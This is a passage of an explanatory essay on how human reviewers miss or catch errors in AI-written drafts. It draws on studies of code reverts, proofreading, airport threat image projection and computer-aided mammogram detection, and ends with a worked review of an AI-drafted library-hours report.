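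The researchers looked at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, often because it caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. Closer human review can't explain this, because the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

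This counts against the idea that AI code led to a sudden flood of serious bugs. It is a weaker test of whether AI code hides bugs, because the revert rate depends on three things:

share of changes reverted = share with a serious bug × share of those bugs that reviewers miss × share of the missed bugs that someone later finds and reverts

Reviewers could miss a larger share of bugs without any rise in reverts if AI code contained fewer bugs. Reverts could also stay flat if a smaller share of the missed bugs led to a revert during the study. A bug that is hard to spot in review may take users longer to notice, and the study ended only months after AI had begun to write most of the code. Developers may also fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

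There is some weak evidence of this. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for new AI code or older bugs. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which suggests that many of the fixes weren't for problems in those changes. But the researchers couldn't trace fixes to the files that had caused the problem, so they treat this as only suggestive.

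He and colleagues call reverts and follow-up fixes crude measures that miss many defects. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out a slower decline. The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, so a steady share of reverts would still mean about three times as many.

### Hiding errors better but leaving fewer

Reviewers can miss a larger share of the errors in an AI draft than in a human draft, and the AI draft can still have fewer errors left after review. This table shows how, using invented numbers.

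| | Rough human draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 10 | 3 |
| Share caught | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 8 | 1.8 |
| Share missed | 20% | 40% |
| Errors left | 2 | 1.2 |

The figures aren't whole numbers because they are averages over many drafts. The reviewer misses twice the share of errors in the AI draft, but the AI draft still ends up with fewer errors because it started with so few, like the newer machine translation in Yamada's experiment.

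The AI draft would lose this advantage if it started with more than five errors, because the reviewer would then miss more than two. The advantage would also disappear if the reviewer caught less than a third of the AI draft's three errors. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a third, so a rate that low is possible, although the experiment can't show how many errors they would have caught in human drafts.

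The advantage would also disappear if each error left in the AI draft did twice as much harm, or if the organisation used AI to produce twice as many documents. Either change would make the 1.2 errors equivalent to 2.4.

The right measure therefore depends on the decision. An organisation choosing between AI and human drafts should compare how many errors remain after review and how much harm they do. A reviewer who already has an AI draft needs to know what share of its errors she is likely to miss. If she usually catches 80 per cent of errors in human drafts but a smaller share in AI drafts, and assumes the rates are the same, she will trust an AI draft too much when she finds no errors in it.

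## What helps reviewers see past their expectations

A reviewer can change how she looks for errors in an AI draft. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on people who search images rather than read documents. The right remedy depends on whether she fails to look at the error, fails to recognise it or decides it is harmless. Making her look at every word, for example, won't help if she then dismisses what she sees.

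### Reading every word

For text, the best direct evidence favours reading aloud. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner compared it with silent reading and with a hard-to-read font that might have slowed readers down. The Learning Scientists describe the second of their two experiments, in which each passage contained one to five errors in grammar or word choice, the kinds that spelling and grammar checkers are less likely to find. People did far better reading aloud than with either of the other methods.

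Reading aloud probably helps because readers who have to pronounce every word can't skip the short, predictable ones. If so, it should help them catch "of" in place of "or", but not "mail" in place of "male", which sounds the same. Because readers don't notice the benefit, they may not keep reading aloud unless somebody asks them to.

The main drawback of reading aloud is that it takes longer. People read aloud at roughly two-thirds of their silent speed, so a 3,000-word report takes about 14 minutes instead of nine.

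Reading aloud may also do little for errors of reasoning. In *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension* (Roberts, Hu and colleagues, 2023), students read some short passages aloud and others silently, then answered questions about them. In the first experiment, 47 students got 80 per cent of the answers right after reading aloud and 72 per cent after reading silently. But across four experiments, reading aloud consistently helped only with questions about details stated in the text, not with questions about its theme or what followed from it. The students weren't looking for errors, but the result suggests that reading aloud is better for catching a wrong word than a conclusion that doesn't follow.

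Layout may help a little. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed research on how the look of a text affects readers. Wider line spacing and larger type, up to a point, seemed to help. They also suggest covering part of the text or working in short sections, but they call their advice tentative because so few studies have tested proofreading itself. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, showing people each display in two halves did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, which gives some reason to doubt that short sections help.

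### Looking for one kind of error at a time

Many editors read a text once for spelling, again for sense and perhaps a third time for figures. The evidence that separate passes help is indirect. In a study by Schotter and colleagues, proofreaders read differently depending on whether they expected misspellings or wrong words, which suggests that one pass can't suit both equally well. A direct test would plant both kinds of error in a text and give two groups the same total time to find them, one in a single slow pass and the other in two faster passes.

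At the speeds of Schotter's proofreaders, a reviewer would take ten minutes to check a 3,000-word report for misspellings and another 13 to check it for wrong words. Software can catch most of the misspellings, so she should probably spend her time on the errors it misses.

Narrow passes also carry a risk, because a reviewer who looks only for spelling and figures may miss a flawed argument, just as radiologists asked to mark lung nodules missed a large breast cancer. Checklists are meant to prevent this, but their results are mixed. Almost every radiologist found the cancer when Williams and colleagues supplied a list of abnormalities to look for, but the checklist that Lavender and Greer's radiologists completed after each scan made no difference. Braz and Aeberhard's code reviewers, who were told to focus on security, did not do significantly better with a security checklist, even one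 tailored to the code, than with the instruction alone.

Telling reviewers to look for a particular kind of problem seems to matter more than the form of the instruction. A list probably helps most when it includes something the reviewer would not otherwise have looked for, and when she reads it before she starts searching. Lists take time to go through and can't cover every possible error.

To catch errors outside a targeted search, a reviewer may do better to end with specific questions, such as "What would make this conclusion wrong?", than to ask herself whether she has missed anything. Radiologists in a study by Williams and colleagues missed more than half the abnormalities on abdominal scans when asked to mark any region of concern. However, none of the experiments on radiologists tested a general second look after a targeted search.

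### Planting errors in live work

Reviewers who rarely come across errors become less likely to report them, and an organisation can change that by planting some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two reasons to expect better detection: screeners see threats more often, and they get regular feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide.

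The best evidence that planting errors improves detection comes from Becker and colleagues' experiments, in which students searched displays for letters. In the eye-tracking experiment, the extra displays raised the share of letters found in ordinary displays from 68 to 76 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. Students got better at finding even the letter that appeared in only a fifth of the extra displays, but not a letter that never appeared in them. An organisation that plants errors should therefore include every kind it cares about, even if some appear only occasionally.

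The students also saw planted targets far more often than airport screeners do. A quarter of their displays were planted, which raised the share containing a letter from 20 to 40 per cent. Airports typically add threats to only 1 to 4 per cent of bags, which may not have the same effect.

The largest study of the airport system, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested whether screeners' scores on planted images measure real skill. It analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items on average. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.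 The study had no comparison with screening without planted images, so it didn't test whether planting them helps screeners.

Planted images are therefore useful for ranking screeners, but they overstate how well screeners detect real items. Screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items, probably because some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled with experience and training, or they may have recognized images they had seen before, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

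Measuring one person's performance takes many planted errors. In the periods when the images were hard enough, a screener had to see about 100 of them before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80 per cent when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 per cent took an average of 214 images. A company that planted one error in each report would need 100 to 200 reports per reviewer.

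Document reviewers would face two further problems. The airport system removes the fake threat as soon as the screener responds, but in a report somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one the reviewer misses, or they will remain in the finished work. Reviewers may also come to treat finding the planted errors as the whole task. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no planted image.

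### Forming a judgement before seeing the aid's

Planting errors changes how often a reviewer expects to find one. When software has already checked the work, its result also shapes her expectations, so a natural remedy is to have her judge the work before she sees that result.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested this with 20 people from a University of Warwick volunteer pool, who were 19 on average and had no training in reading mammograms. They looked for cancers that Kunar had pasted onto normal mammograms, in sessions of 1,000 images of which 100 contained a cancer. The detection aid marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images and left 20 unmarked. In one session, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, people searched and answered, then saw the marks and answered again.

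Searching first cut the average miss rate from 29 to 21 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit came mainly from cancers where the aid had marked the wrong place. For cancers where it had marked nothing, the difference was not statistically significant.

It also had a cost. When the mark was correct, people who had searched first missed 11 per cent of the cancers, compared with 6 per cent when the mark was there from the start. Kunar suggests that some stuck to their first answer even when the aid was right. Whether the procedure helps overall therefore depends on how good the aid is:

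break-even share of errors marked correctly = gain when the aid fails ÷ (gain when the aid fails + loss when it is right)

Searching first lowered detection by 5 percentage points on cancers that the aid marked correctly and, going by the published averages, raised it by about 15 to 28 points on cancers that the aid failed to mark correctly. The range depends on how Kunar weighted the different kinds of trial. At those rates, searching first would reduce misses overall only if the aid correctly marked less than about 74 to 85 per cent of cancers. Kunar's aid marked 60 per cent. The modern mammogram system described earlier flags 74 per cent at its strict setting and 94 per cent at its sensitive one. If radiologists behaved like Kunar's students, searching first would make little difference at the strict setting and increase misses at the sensitive one.

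Expert reviewers may not behave like those students, who spent an average of 1.3 seconds on their first look. Trained readers search for much longer and know what they are looking for. But in Pesapane's experiment, wrong suggestions misled breast radiologists almost as often when they gave their own answer first as when they saw the suggestion first.

Knowing that help is coming may also make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of the image on their first look when they expected marks afterwards than when they had no aid. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, notes that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial had good results, but we can't attribute them to this order because the trial didn't compare it with any other.

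Leaving the aid optional doesn't work well. In another experiment, Kunar let 20 people choose after each answer whether to see the marks, and they asked for them on only 34 per cent of trials. They missed 32 per cent of the cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks appeared automatically, although they raised fewer false alarms (17 per cent, compared with 30). They asked for the marks about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one, so they weren't saving the aid for the cases where they needed it.

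### Warning reviewers that the aid makes mistakes

A warning takes less time than a second look at every image. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested two versions of a warning, again with people who had no medical training. In each experiment, half of the 40 participants read a warning and half read praise for the aid.

The mild warning said that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly, and it had no effect on misses or false alarms. The strong warning said that the marks were often wrong and told people to ignore them. When half the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the aid had marked the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms over marks on healthy images. They were no worse at finding cancers that the aid had marked correctly.

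When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Real screening is closer to this case because cancers are even rarer there. At both frequencies, the warning failed to significantly help people find cancers that the aid had left unmarked.

The comparison also exaggerates what a warning can do. The other group had read that the marks accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use them, so some of the difference may come from that praise rather than the warning. The fall in misses was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Anyone who fully obeyed the strong warning would have gained nothing from the aid, but correct marks still helped the warned group, so they can't have ignored the marks. A hospital that has paid for an AI system is unlikely to tell radiologists not to use it, and nobody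 has shown that a more sensible message, such as the aid's actual miss rate, would work as well.

Kunar and Watson suggest that warnings might help trainees most, and cite a study in which more experienced radiologists relied less on the marks. Other information given with the work has had mixed results. Atlassian's "early draft" label, which came with a request for feedback, seemed to restore reviewers' willingness to criticise. Heatmaps helped radiologists in one small experiment, but explanations did little in a larger one.

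### A second reader who decides alone

A second person can catch an error at whatever stage the first reader missed it. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration. Kunar describes a 2021 experiment in which two people found more cancers than one, but the reason depended on how they worked. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs who searched separately became less reluctant to report a rare target.

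Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed because an earlier experiment found that searching in pairs did not reduce the effect of rarity. Two readers also help less than they would if their misses were unrelated. If each misses 30 of 100 errors, and their misses are unrelated, only nine will get past both. But if 20 of those errors are so hard that neither reader ever catches them, and each misses ten of the other 80 at random, about 21 will get past both. A second reader with the same training and expectations may therefore add little, while somebody from another field could catch errors that look normal to both experts.

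False alarms add up too. If two readers each wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound items, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will flag 19 per cent. This is why British screening needs arbitration, and why the method takes more than twice as long as a single reading.

It seems sensible to hide the first reader's verdict from the second, since people tend to follow an AI's verdict even when it is wrong. The case for hiding comments is weaker, because Spadini and colleagues found no clear sign that a comment about one kind of bug made code reviewers overlook others. According to Conti's account of MASAI, the second radiologist in ordinary screening there could see the first one's assessment. None of these studies directly compared hiding the first reader's verdict with showing it.

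### A worked review

Suppose a town council has asked an AI for a 600-word report on whether its libraries should stay open until 9 p.m. The AI had a spreadsheet and a staff survey from a three-month trial. The report recommends longer hours at every branch and reads well, but it contains five errors:

- It says evening visits rose by 18 per cent. The spreadsheet shows a rise from 400 to 452 a week, which is 13 per cent.
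- It says staff had no concerns about safety. In the survey, they did.
- It doesn't mention what the extra hours would cost.
- It says branches could open late "on Saturdays of Sundays".
- It applies the result to all branches, although the trial took place only in the two busiest.

The council officer sends the report out marked as an early draft and asks for criticism. Before opening it, the reviewer spends a few minutes looking at the spreadsheet and the survey and listing what a good report would have to cover, including visits, costs, staff views and which branches took part. When she compares her list with the draft, she sees that costs are missing. Nothing in the draft itself would have prompted her to think of them.

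She then makes a separate pass for facts, ignoring the style and comparing each claim with its source. She recalculates the percentage instead of judging whether 18 looks reasonable, and she finds the survey question on safety instead of relying on the summary. This exposes the first two errors.

Next, she reads the report aloud, which takes about three minutes, and stumbles over "Saturdays of Sundays". She then asks what would make the recommendation wrong, and whether the evidence covers everywhere the recommendation would apply. Answering the second question, she finds the problem with the two busiest branches. Finally, a colleague who knows about library budgets reads a copy without her comments.

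| Step | Error it exposes | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the report as an early draft and ask for criticism | None directly | This setting: one company's experiment with an AI-polished proposal |
| List what the report should cover before reading it | Missing costs | Carried over from untrained people searching mammograms; little benefit among radiologists |
| Check each claim against its source | Wrong percentage, reversed survey finding | Partly from text: proofreaders adjust to the errors they expect. Separate passes themselves are untested |
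| Read aloud | "of" for "or" | Text, but not AI-written reports |
| Ask specific questions about the argument | Result applied to all branches | Carried over from radiologists given a list and code reviewers told to look for security flaws |
| Give a colleague a clean copy | Anything the reviewer missed | Carried over from mammogram searches, with mixed results |

The example makes the steps look more reliable than they are, because each error is one that a step can catch. A real reviewer might leave costs off her list, or check the percentage against the wrong column. If she has time for only one step, she should check the claims against their sources. The wrong percentage and the reversed survey finding both read well, so she could go through the report several times without noticing either.
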